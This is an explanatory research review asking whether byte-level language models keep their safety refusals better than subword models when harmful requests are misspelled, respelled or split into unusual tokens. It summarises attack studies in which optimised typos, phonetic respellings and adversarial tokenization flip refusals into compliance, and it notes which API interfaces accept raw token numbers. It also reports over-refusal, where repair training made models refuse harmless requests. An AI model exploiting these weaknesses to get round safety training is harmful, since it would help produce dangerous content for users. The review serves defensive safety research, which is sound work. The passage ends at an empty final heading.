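# Would byte-level language models keep their safety training better when text is misspelled or altered?

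## Tokens, bytes and what safety training teaches

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. Most current models use a tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with its number on that list. The pieces are called subword tokens because rare words are split into several fragments, though common words usually have a piece of their own. A byte-level language model needs no such list because its input is the sequence of bytes in which a computer already stores the text.

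The choice of input matters for safety because chat models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from examples with ordinary spelling. A typo that a human reader barely notices can produce quite different tokens, and refusals sometimes fail when this happens. A model that reads bytes doesn't use those tokens, so it might keep its refusals better.

### Building a vocabulary from frequent pairs

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old data-compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation, where systems typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. The algorithm starts with single characters and a special symbol for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent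 pair into one new symbol, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so the developer sets the vocabulary's size by choosing when to stop.

Their toy example has a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm first merges "r" with the end-of-word symbol, then "l" with "o", "lo" with "w", and "e" with the word-final "r". On new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies these merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower", which is not in the dictionary, becomes "low" and a word-final "er", because no merge joins those two.

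Frequency alone decides what becomes a token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tokenizer built from web text full of the typo "teh" may well give "teh" its own token, while one built from carefully edited text probably will not. Vocabularies have also grown, from 50,257 entries in GPT-2's tokenizer to 128,256 in Llama 3.2's. Many include all 256 byte values as a fallback, so the tokenizer can encode any misspelled word, but it uses different tokens than it would for the correct spelling.

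The model then looks up each token's number in a table of vectors learned during training, and works with the vectors from there on. A token's number has nothing to do with its spelling. If "dogs" is a single token, nothing in the input shows that it contains "dog", so the model has to learn the connection from how people use the two words. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes this lack of direct access to the underlying bytes as a critical difference between tokens and the units of the paper's byte-level model.

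### One word, three readings

Nearly all text on the internet is in UTF-8, an encoding that turns each character into one to four bytes. The standard, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), assigns one byte to each basic English letter, digit and punctuation mark, and more to other characters. The Latin capital A is the byte 41 (in hexadecimal), whereas the Greek capital alpha, which looks the same on most screens, is the two bytes CE 91. The Korean word for the Korean language has three characters and takes nine bytes.

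For plain English, then, reading bytes amounts to reading characters, as *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) notes. A harmless typo shows how both differ from subword tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues use the word "doctor" with its last two letters swapped:

| Reading | "doctor" | "doctro" | Units that stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword, GPT-2 tokenizer | doctor | doct, ro | none |
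| Subword, Llama 3.2 tokenizer | doctor | do, ct, ro | none |
| Character-level | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o | 4 of 6 |
| Byte-level | 64 6F 63 74 6F 72 | 64 6F 63 74 72 6F | 4 of 6 |

In the subword readings, two or three different tokens replace the original one. In the character and byte readings, four of the six units stay in place and the other two swap. If the typist had hit one wrong key instead, five of the six would have stayed. The character and byte readings differ only when the wrong letter is outside the basic English set. With an accented "ó" in the last syllable, a character-level model still receives six units, one of them new, but a byte-level model receives seven, because "ó" takes two bytes.

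The last column of the table does not measure understanding. Altıntaş and colleagues also changed "week" to "weak" in the phrase "The number of days in a week is", and 6 of their 14 models then chose a wrong continuation, although each word has its own token. The edit changes only one byte, but it produces a different word. A byte-level model has to learn that "doctro" almost certainly means "doctor" and also that "weak" does not normally mean "week". Overlap in the input may make the first easier to learn, but the model still has to learn it. Subword models also see many typos in their training text and can often work out the intended word from context.

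Models without a subword tokenizer come in several designs. The simplest is the flat byte model, whose main network takes one step for every byte. The standard example is *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021), which has 256 possible input symbols, one for each byte value, and 3 special ones. In the multilingual text that Xue and colleagues used, a subword token covered 4.1 bytes on average, so a flat byte model needs about four times as many steps for the same passage. Patch-based byte models avoid most of those extra steps by grouping bytes into patches and running the main network once per patch. Examples are the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni and colleagues and H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*. Patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, but a typo may still change where the text is divided.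 There are also character-level models such as CANINE, which *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) lists alongside ByT5 and BLT as an alternative to fixed vocabularies.

### Where refusals come from

A language model learns to refuse requests late in training, and from comparatively little data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, in which the model learns to predict general text, followed by two shorter stages of the same kind on more selective material. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*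 (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining figure.

Safety is only one of many topics in that final stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 recipe, with 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

A supervised safety example pairs a request with the answer the developers want. The answer to a harmful request normally has two parts, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates as a refusal statement (a short stock phrase that declines) and a rationale (an explanation of why). In the training setup of *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), only the words of the answer count towards the training error, so the model is trained to produce a refusal after a given request, but not to predict the request itself.

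Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The better answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless. Training needs both kinds of request. The safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* paired short task requests almost exclusively with refusals, so the training mix also included general instructions with normal answers. Without them, a model could learn to refuse short tasks even when they are harmless.

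Safety training teaches models little about spelling. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. This suggests that models learn to understand misspelled words almost entirely from pretraining, but learn to refuse from a much smaller and cleaner set of examples. A refusal survives a typo only if it is triggered by something that the clean and misspelled requests have in common inside the model. Removing the tokenizer makes the two requests more similar at the input, but they may not be more similar at the point in the model that determines whether it refuses.

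### What to measure

Studies of altered text measure different things under the one heading of robustness, and only some of them concern safety.

**Accuracy on altered text** is the share of ordinary questions that a model still gets right after someone has changed the spelling. Altıntaş and colleagues report it as a relative drop,

(accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on clean text,

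so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. They designed their benchmark for base models, which have been through pretraining only. Such a model has no trained refusals to lose. A low drop is good evidence that it can still read the text, and no evidence at all about what it would decline to do.

The main quantity to measure is how often a model **refuses harmful requests in altered text**. Researchers often report the opposite, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, as scored by a judge that is usually another language model. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) put everyday typos and paraphrases into harmful queries and found that the responses of several open models flipped in both directions, with some unsafe answers turning into refusals. If typos turn ten refusals into answers and ten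 answers into refusals, the ASR stays the same even though the model's behaviour is unstable.

**Wrongful refusal of harmless altered text**, or over-refusal, is the opposite error. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) says safety-trained models tend to link the mere presence of words such as "kill" with refusal, and that in most models over-refusal increases as safety against harmful content increases. Over-refusal has to be measured separately, because a model that refused every message with a typo would refuse every misspelled harmful request but be useless to people who type badly. When Li and colleagues trained models on fragmented prompts, the models for which the training succeeded also refused more benign prompts.

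A model can also appear safe because it reads altered text poorly. If it fails to understand a garbled request, it may reply with something irrelevant, which counts as a failed attack or a missing refusal depending on the judge's rules. Either way, the reply doesn't reflect a judgment about harm. Refusal rates on altered text therefore mean little unless they are reported with the model's accuracy on the same kind of text.

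### The question, stated exactly

Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The gap that matters is

G = R(clean text) − R(altered text).

*When Style Breaks Safety* uses a similar subtraction to define "ASR inflation", the rise in attack success that comes from stylistic patterns unrelated to the harm, such as asking for the answer as a list. Here the surface feature is spelling. The question is whether G is smaller for a byte-level model than for a subword model trained on the same data and given the same safety training.

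A model whose refusal rate drops less when text is altered can still be less safe. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 95% of harmful requests in clean text and 65% in altered text has a gap of 30 points. Another that refuses 60% and 50% has a gap of only 10 points, but it refuses fewer harmful requests in both cases. A comparison should therefore report both refusal rates as well as the gap, along with how often each model refuses harmless requests in altered text.

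"The same data" can also mean either the same number of tokens or the same amount of text. In TokSuite, every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer. If the amount of text is equal instead, a flat byte model takes many more training steps. Experimenters should say which they matched.

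Chance during pretraining also affects which jailbreaks work on a model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 small models, from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training runs per pretraining run. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which put a harmful request in wording meant to avoid a refusal. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, which differed only in their random seed. Differences between such runs also accounted for about a third of the variation in overall failure rates.

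All of those models read subword tokens, and the prompts did not focus on misspellings, but the results still apply to the design of a tokenizer experiment. If the experiment compared only one subword model with one byte-level model, a difference in G could come from the tokenizer or from chance variation between the two training runs. A convincing test would need several runs of each type. There appears to be no published comparison of refusals even for one matched pair. Existing measurements cover accuracy in byte-level models and refusals in subword models, so any answer has to be inferred from these.

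## Why a misspelling can weaken a refusal in a subword model

The usual explanation is that the tokenizer splits a misspelled safety-relevant word into unfamiliar pieces, which trigger refusal less strongly than the whole word would have. On this account, the model still works out what the request means, so it answers.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation on five models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. They searched for edits that broke up safety-relevant words. These edits changed the start of the reply from refusal to compliance for 80 to 100% of the harmful requests that the models had refused, but only 48% of those reversals led to harmful output. An optimizer chose the edits, so the figures are close to a worst case and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary typo has this effect.

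The distance between the two figures comes from what the larger one counts. Chat models tend to commit themselves with the first token of a reply. Refusals begin with tokens such as "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". Before choosing a token, the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The same three researchers turn these scores into a single number in another paper, Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*:

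F = (average logit of the refusal tokens) − (average logit of the compliance tokens).

A positive F predicts a refusal and a negative F predicts an answer. In three model families, the sign of F correctly predicted the response to 94 to 100% of harmful prompts. The sign is less reliable after an optimizer has pushed F across zero. Across five models, 29 to 65% of these reversals produced harmful output.

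A reply can also start differently and still be a refusal. Liu and colleagues found about 50 neurons, 0.014% of the total, that control the form a refusal takes. Switching them off changed the format of the reply for 80% of 520 harmful requests, but only three replies contained harmful content, and all three carried disclaimers. Some of the reversals in the five-model experiment may also be changes of wording. The 48% figure is therefore the better estimate of the damage, but it depends on the judge. Li and colleagues put the uncertainty in their absolute success rates at plus or minus 18 percentage points.

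### How much depends on one word

A misspelling can weaken a refusal only if the refusal depends on the misspelled word. Li and colleagues altered different words and found that the disruption came from changing the safety-relevant ones. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) provides independent evidence from eight models in four families, without using misspellings. The researchers took 130 prompts that all eight models had answered and added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. One model refused more often even though it could usually identify the added word as out of place.

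Removing a harmful word has a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues replaced the word that named the harm in harmful requests with a synonym that had no harmful associations, and refusals fell by 8 to 23 points. They could do this for only 64% of the requests, often because no such synonym exists. Most refusals survived the change, so the rest of the request must also contribute. The searched-for edits had reversal rates of 80% and above, which suggests that they do more than hide one word. The two studies also measured refusals differently, since Zhang and colleagues looked for an explicit refusal anywhere in ten sampled replies.

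Their results suggest why the particular token matters. For one model, Qwen3.5-4B, they measured how far each of 71,583 words moved the model's internal state towards refusal. They could predict this distance fairly well from the vector that the model looks up for the word before any processing (a rank correlation of 0.78). A misspelling replaces that vector with the vectors of other tokens. These probably move the state less far towards refusal unless the model first recognizes the intended word, but this is an inference, because the experiment contained no misspelled words.

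Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested misspelled words directly in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*. They wrote 460 harmful requests in English, in a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters, and in the same mix with the sensitive words respelled by sound. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 6% for English, 34% for the mix and 63% for the mix with respellings, so about half of the increase came from mixing languages. The respellings also raised the rate further in GPT-4o-mini, but not in Gemma or Mistral, which had already answered most of the mixed-language requests.

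To find out why, Aswal and Jaiswal used integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for an output among the input tokens. They applied it to a standard refusal, so a high score means that the token pushed the model towards refusing. In the English and mixed versions of their main example, the safety-relevant words had high scores at the input and well into the network, in some cases up to layer 16 of 32. In the respelled version, the tokenizer split the same words into short pieces with no obvious link to the subject, and their scores were low.

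This fits the fragmentation account, but it doesn't establish that the tokenizer is the root cause, as the paper's title implies it is. Aswal and Jaiswal ran the analysis on a small set of prompts, which they selected because the respelling had worked on them. In the main example, one of the two altered words is a Hindi translation, not a misspelling. Any respelling also changes the letters and the tokens together, so a low score could be due to either. In a study of harmless text, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by pairing each sentence containing a typo with a correctly spelled version split into the same number of tokens. A refusal experiment with that control, which would change a request's token boundaries but not its spelling, would show how much of the effect is due to the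 tokenizer.

### Where the refusal signal fails

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, processes text in a stack of layers, typically 30 or so in models of this size. To find the layers where a model starts to process a clean and an altered prompt differently, researchers can use activation patching. They copy internal values from one run of the model into another at a chosen layer and check whether the behaviour changes. Using this method, Li and colleagues traced the disrupted refusal signal to roughly the last 30% of layers, or about the last ten in a 32-layer model.

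Aswal and Jaiswal arrived at a similar place by another route. At each layer of Llama-3-8B they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, to tell harmful English requests from harmless ones. Then they applied the probes, without retraining, to the respelled mixed-language versions:

| Part of the network | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on respelled Hindi-English |
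|---|---|---|
| Input | about 99% | about 50% |
| Layers 7 to 17 | about 99% | up to about 99% |
| Layers 24 to 32 | about 99% | about 50% |

With two equal classes, guessing would achieve 50%. So in the middle of the network, the model represents a respelled harmful request much like an English one, but this resemblance disappears in later layers. The probes may be detecting topic as well as harm, because the harmless requests came from a general-purpose dataset. Hindi could also account for some of the divergence in later layers, since all the altered prompts contained it. The result still agrees with the patching experiments, which used a different method and different alterations.

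In ordinary text, the effect of a single word on refusal also appears in late layers. Zhang and colleagues compared harm-related words with neutral ones in Qwen3.5-4B. At the word's own position, the difference in internal state was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted whether the model would refuse. Just before the reply began, different harm-related words shifted the internal state in a common direction, and this shift did predict refusal. Late feed-forward layers, which transform each position separately, contributed 73% of the shift. The model evidently identifies the word early and adds its effect on refusal much later.

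*HARC* (2026) finds one internal direction that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two diverge most in the late layers. A model could therefore detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. Misspellings could work this way, although *HARC* deals with jailbreaks in general.

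When Liu and colleagues switched off the neurons they had identified, F fell by 61% in a Qwen model but did not fall in a Gemma model, where a normalization step after the feed-forward layers protects the signal. But Li and colleagues found that misspellings disrupt refusals in both families, so the weakness doesn't seem to depend on a particular arrangement of neurons.

### How much of the meaning survives

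Several studies of harmless text show that subword models are good at recovering words from unfamiliar pieces, and some of the studies show how the models do it. This ability matters because a model that failed to understand a misspelled request would have little harmful content to give.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) split words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token into two to five pieces. At each layer, it compared the model's internal vector for the last piece with the entries in the model's table of token vectors. For 93.2% of the split words, the closest entry was the original whole word in at least one layer. For words with typos (two letters swapped, one deleted or one added), the figure was 66%. The best single layer recovered over 80% of the split words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. In this recovery process, attention first carries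 information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward layers then supply a representation of the complete word.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found that this reassembly is concentrated in the first 6 to 30% of layers in twelve models from eight families. That is far earlier than the layers where refusals break down. Reassembly doesn't always succeed, and a poor reconstruction in the early layers still affects the output. If "advanced" reaches Llama-2-7B as "ad" and "vanced", the model continues the text almost exactly as it would after the normal token. If the pieces are "advance" and "d", it apparently treats the "d" as the start of a new word and predicts continuations such as "raft". Across the word list, the best-reassembled fifth of splits led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst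 fifth.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model recovers the meaning of a fragmented word from context, as accounts of the problem often say. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words in 7,556 passages and compared how three Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, represented each scrambled word and its original. Light scrambling left the two representations nearly identical by the final layer, while completely scrambling the inner letters lowered their similarity to about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Blanking out all the surrounding words made hardly any difference, which indicates that the models were working mainly from the letters.

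Tsuji and colleagues give context a larger role. They found neurons that respond to typos but not to unusual splits of correctly spelled words. Many of these neurons are in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with wider context. This evidence is less direct than that of Wei and colleagues, who removed the context. But scrambling a word keeps all its letters, while the most damaging typos delete or replace some. Context probably matters more when the remaining letters no longer identify the word.

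Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of comprehension in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They altered the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and counted correct answers. One treatment shuffled all the letters of a word at random. Another made four typos in a word, in this order: a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion. They applied each treatment to between 30% and 100% of the words with three or more letters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at 30% and 100%.

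| Model | Clean text | 30% of words shuffled | All words shuffled | 30% of words with typos | All words with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 69.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 83.0 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 62.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 2.0 |
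| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 57.5 | 7.1 | 33.1 | 1.5 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner solved nine problems in ten when every eligible word was an anagram, though few people could read such text. Typos reduced accuracy more than shuffling did because they remove information. Zhuo and colleagues also gave two models correctly spelled problems split into single characters. Qwen3-30B solved 91.4% of them, compared with 94.1% with normal tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3%, compared with 93.6%. Splitting words at random places lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in either model. Splitting alone therefore impairs large models' comprehension only slightly, and the changed letters cause most of the loss when text is misspelled.

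These results are limited evidence about refusals because the models could write out their reasoning. Qwen3-30B nearly always began by restating the altered problem in clean English, except when typos had made most words unrecoverable. The first token largely determines whether a model refuses, and it comes before any such restatement, so in principle a model could start to comply before it had fully worked out the request. But restating doesn't explain much of the performance. With 30% of words shuffled, Qwen3-30B solved 71.6% of problems without special instructions and 68.8% when told not to rewrite them, so most of the decoding must happen as the model reads.

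The small models in the table are a better guide to the safety experiments, because Li and colleagues tested models of about this size, including Qwen3-4B itself. Models with 4 or 8 billion parameters also fail to understand heavily altered text, but a harmful request with a few altered words is much easier to understand. Aswal and Jaiswal's respellings changed about 11% of the text in their prompts. Among replies that were not refusals, a judge model rated 95% of Llama-3-8B's as relevant to the original request, and 99% of GPT-4o-mini's, but only 74% of Mistral's and 65% of Gemma's.

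The evidence suggests that altered text weakens refusal in stronger models much more than it weakens comprehension. Weaker models have trouble with both. Some attacks on them seem to succeed but produce text that has little to do with the request, and better comprehension could make these models' answers to altered requests more harmful.

### Attempts to repair the refusal

If safety training fails on fragmented words because it never included any, developers could add some. Li and colleagues found no fragmented prompts in the 30,000 public training examples they searched. Their detector is unlikely to have missed them, since it caught at least 99% of deliberately fragmented prompts in a control test. Companies' private training data could be different.

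Li and colleagues then tested the remedy under 68 experimental conditions, and trained 55 versions of the models to do so. Preference training with DPO did not reliably fix the problem. In three of the five families, they could rule out the size of the prompt pool as a confounder, and in those three no configuration consistently lowered the attack success rate across random seeds and prompt pools. A developer who ran one configuration once might well have seen an improvement and concluded that the problem was solved.

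Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts eliminated the attack in three of the five model families, but those models also refused more benign requests. Li and colleagues call this global collapse and propose a paired test, Conv-Benign, to distinguish it from selective repair. One plausible reason is that refusing more often is easier to learn than recognizing safety-relevant words split into unfamiliar pieces, and satisfies the training objective about as well.

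They conclude that the missing examples are necessary for a repair but not sufficient, at least with their training method. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with a rank of 16, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training all the weights, or including altered examples from the start of safety training, might succeed where a small correction applied afterwards did not.

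Aswal and Jaiswal tried a different kind of repair on Llama-3-8B. They froze the network up to layer 17, the point after which their probes stopped working on altered text, and trained only the layers above it. They trained the model to produce similar internal states and similar output probabilities for the English and respelled versions of a prompt, giving the two goals equal weight. They used the model's existing response to the English version as the target, and the training data contained no refusal labels.

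Afterwards the probes reached 90 to 99% accuracy on altered prompts in the upper layers, up from about 50%. The attack success rate on 521 automatically respelled requests fell from 46% to 22%, and 91% of the replies that were not refusals were still relevant. Changing only the upper layers recovered about half of the lost refusals, which supports the view that the failure happens there. The results are weaker evidence of a usable fix, because nearly half of the successful attacks still worked. Attack success and relevance also don't measure whether the model had begun to refuse harmless misspelled requests, which was the problem with the supervised repairs.

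### What reading bytes would change

What follows about byte-level models is inference. The first step of the explanation doesn't apply to them, because they have no subword tokens for a misspelling to break up. But a byte-level model trained on the same 30,000 examples would also have seen safety-relevant words only in their normal spelling, so a misspelled one would be a byte sequence it had never been trained to refuse.

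The location of the failure is another reason to doubt that byte-level models would do better. Subword models already largely match a misspelled word to the normal one in their early layers. In Llama-3-8B, a probe halfway up the network gave similar results for harmful requests in altered and clean spelling, but the refusal still failed. Safety training on clean text would encourage the upper layers to respond only to a narrow range of internal states. If they do, making the altered and clean inputs more alike might not help. A byte-level model also has upper layers and would get the same safety training, so it could fail in the same way.

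However, subword models don't match every misspelled word to the intended one. Llama-2-7B never recovered the intended word for a third of the misspellings that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and Busigin and Pinter show that a badly reassembled word still distorts the network's final output. A probe can classify a whole prompt correctly even if the model's representation of one crucial word is slightly off, and that error may be enough to weaken a refusal. Part of the error arises because a subword model reads tokens and has to learn how they are spelled, whereas a byte-level model receives the letters directly. If a byte-level model reconstructs misspelled words more accurately as a result, its upper layers will receive input closer to what they received in safety training.

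Researchers could test which of these two arguments is right by measuring how accurately a subword model reconstructs each misspelled safety-relevant word, then checking whether refusals fail mainly where the reconstruction is poor. If they do, a byte-level model has an advantage. If refusals fail just as often for words that the model reconstructs well, the problem is in what safety training taught the upper layers, and changing the input units would not fix it.

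Bytes could also make the damage easier to repair, even if they don't prevent it. Two misspellings of the same word may have no tokens in common, so learning to refuse one gives a subword model limited help with the other. In bytes, both still share most of their sequence with the correct spelling and with each other. Training on a modest number of altered examples might then cover many more misspellings and be less likely to make the model refuse everything. Testing this would mean repeating the repair grid on a byte-level model.

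## One string, many token sequences

Reading single bytes completely removes one weakness of subword models. A tokenizer always turns a given string into the same sequence of tokens, its canonical segmentation, but the vocabulary usually allows many other ways to split that string. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Tokens", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "Tok" and "ens", although its vocabulary also allows "Tok", "en" and "s". A model that learned from canonical segmentations may respond differently to the others, even though the text is identical.

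Pretraining text and safety examples go through the tokenizer, so models train on them only in canonical form. The main exception is text that models generate themselves. Gemma, for instance, gives a probability of 0.52 to "tongueless" split as "tongue" and "less", and 0.47 to the tokenizer's own split, "tong", "uel" and "ess". LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes reinforcement learning software that keeps the tokens a model generated, so some non-canonical sequences enter training, but they come from the model's replies and not from users' requests.

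### Counting the segmentations

Let N(i) be the number of ways to split the first i characters of a string into tokens. There is one way to split an empty string, so N(0) = 1. Any segmentation of the first i characters ends with some token. If that token has k characters, the tokens before it form a segmentation of the first i − k characters. Therefore

N(i) = the sum of N(i − k) over all tokens that end at position i, where k is the token's length.

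The toy tokenizer of Sennrich and colleagues splits the word "lower" into "low" and "er". We ignore the end-of-word symbol here and assume that the vocabulary contains the word's five single letters plus "lo", "low" and "er".

| Position | Text so far | Tokens that end here | Number of segmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | none | 1 |
| 1 | l | l | N(0) = 1 |
| 2 | lo | o, lo | N(1) + N(0) = 2 |
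| 3 | low | w, low | N(2) + N(0) = 3 |
| 4 | lowe | e | N(3) = 3 |
| 5 | lower | r, er | N(4) + N(3) = 6 |

There are three ways to spell "low" and two ways to spell "er", which makes six segmentations. Only one of them is canonical.

Real vocabularies allow many more segmentations. If every part of a word were a token, each gap between letters could be cut or left alone, so a word of n letters would have 2^(n−1) segmentations, as *PBoS* (2020) states. The word "lower" would have 16. Geh and colleagues counted 52 for "Tokens" in Llama 2's vocabulary, more than the 32 that six letters allow, presumably because the tokenizer puts a space symbol before the word. The abstract of their paper has more than 10^267 segmentations.

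If the vocabulary is the 256 single bytes and i counts bytes, exactly one token ends at each position, and its length is 1. The recursion becomes N(i) = N(i − 1), so N(i) = 1 for a text of any length.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) calls a model tokenization-invariant if it gives about the same output for any two token sequences that decode to the same string. A flat byte model meets this condition without any training, because each string has only one byte sequence. This guarantee doesn't cover different byte strings that look alike on screen, such as Latin and Greek capital A. Patch-based models compute their patch boundaries from the text, so a user can't choose them separately.

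### What an unusual segmentation does

Subword models understand non-canonical segmentations fairly well, and not only in the math problems of Zhuo and colleagues. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 mostly English benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*, splitting the prompts either at random into smaller tokens or into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average.

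| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Other tests found larger losses. Ghosh and Jyothi ran six tasks in 27 languages and found that random segmentation lowered scores by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama model with about a billion parameters lost 29.8% of its accuracy.

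Zheng and colleagues also found that base models given a prompt split into characters often wrote garbled replies full of spelling mistakes, though some replies were still on topic. Instruction-tuned models answered fluently. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model understand the prompt but perceive it as misspelled, and that base models imitate the supposed mistakes. An unusual segmentation therefore has something in common with a typo for a subword model, but the typo-specific neurons that Tsuji and colleagues found indicate that the two are not equivalent.

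Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that subword models can become less likely to refuse a harmful request when its text is split into tokens differently than usual, even though they still understand it.

These tests changed the tokens but not the letters, so they show that token boundaries alone can weaken a refusal, which the misspelling experiments could not. It is still unclear how much token boundaries contribute when someone makes an ordinary typo, because typos split text differently from these tests. The paper proposes that pretraining uses enough data for a model to learn what a text means under many segmentations, while safety training uses far less and may not teach it to refuse under as many. A flat byte model could have the same imbalance between pretraining and safety training, but nobody could exploit it by resegmenting a request.

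### Who can choose the tokens

To use a non-canonical segmentation, a person has to give the model token numbers instead of text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because the tokenizer is a separate program that they can bypass. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window controls only the string, which the tokenizer always splits the canonical way. If they type "doctro", the model receives the canonical segmentation of "doctro".

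Some hosted models accept token numbers directly, so whether a user can submit them depends on the interface rather than on where the model runs. Many applications exchange only text with the model, and vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that chat interfaces of the kind OpenAI introduced have historically returned only strings. But OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for a different interface, lists an array of tokens as a valid prompt and names three older models that accept it, including gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* also accepts prompts that the user has already tokenized.

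A provider can close this route without changing the model by accepting only text, or by converting submitted tokens back to text and tokenizing them again. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck note that a text-only interface removes access that some users need for fine-tuning or embeddings. Converting the tokens can lose information, because some tokenizers have several token numbers for the same text. Gemma 2, for example, has two for the letter "q". Neither measure helps with open-weight models, because their users control the surrounding software.

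The safety benefit of reading bytes therefore depends on the form of access:

| Access | Can the user choose the segmentation? | What a flat byte model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | Nothing against this weakness |
| Hosted, accepts token numbers | Yes | Protection that the provider could also get by retokenizing |
| Open weights | Yes | Protection that the user cannot switch off |

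Even in the last case the benefit is limited, because a person who has the weights can also fine-tune a byte-level model until it stops refusing.

Unusual segmentations can also arise by accident. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes remove tokens from a vocabulary or replace the tokenizer after pretraining, to save computation or to support another language. The model then receives the same sentence split into different tokens from those it learned, even if the user only typed text. Whether it refuses less reliably as a result probably depends on how much further training it receives. A flat byte model has no such vocabulary to change, so its developers would not face this problem.

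### Byte probabilities from a subword model

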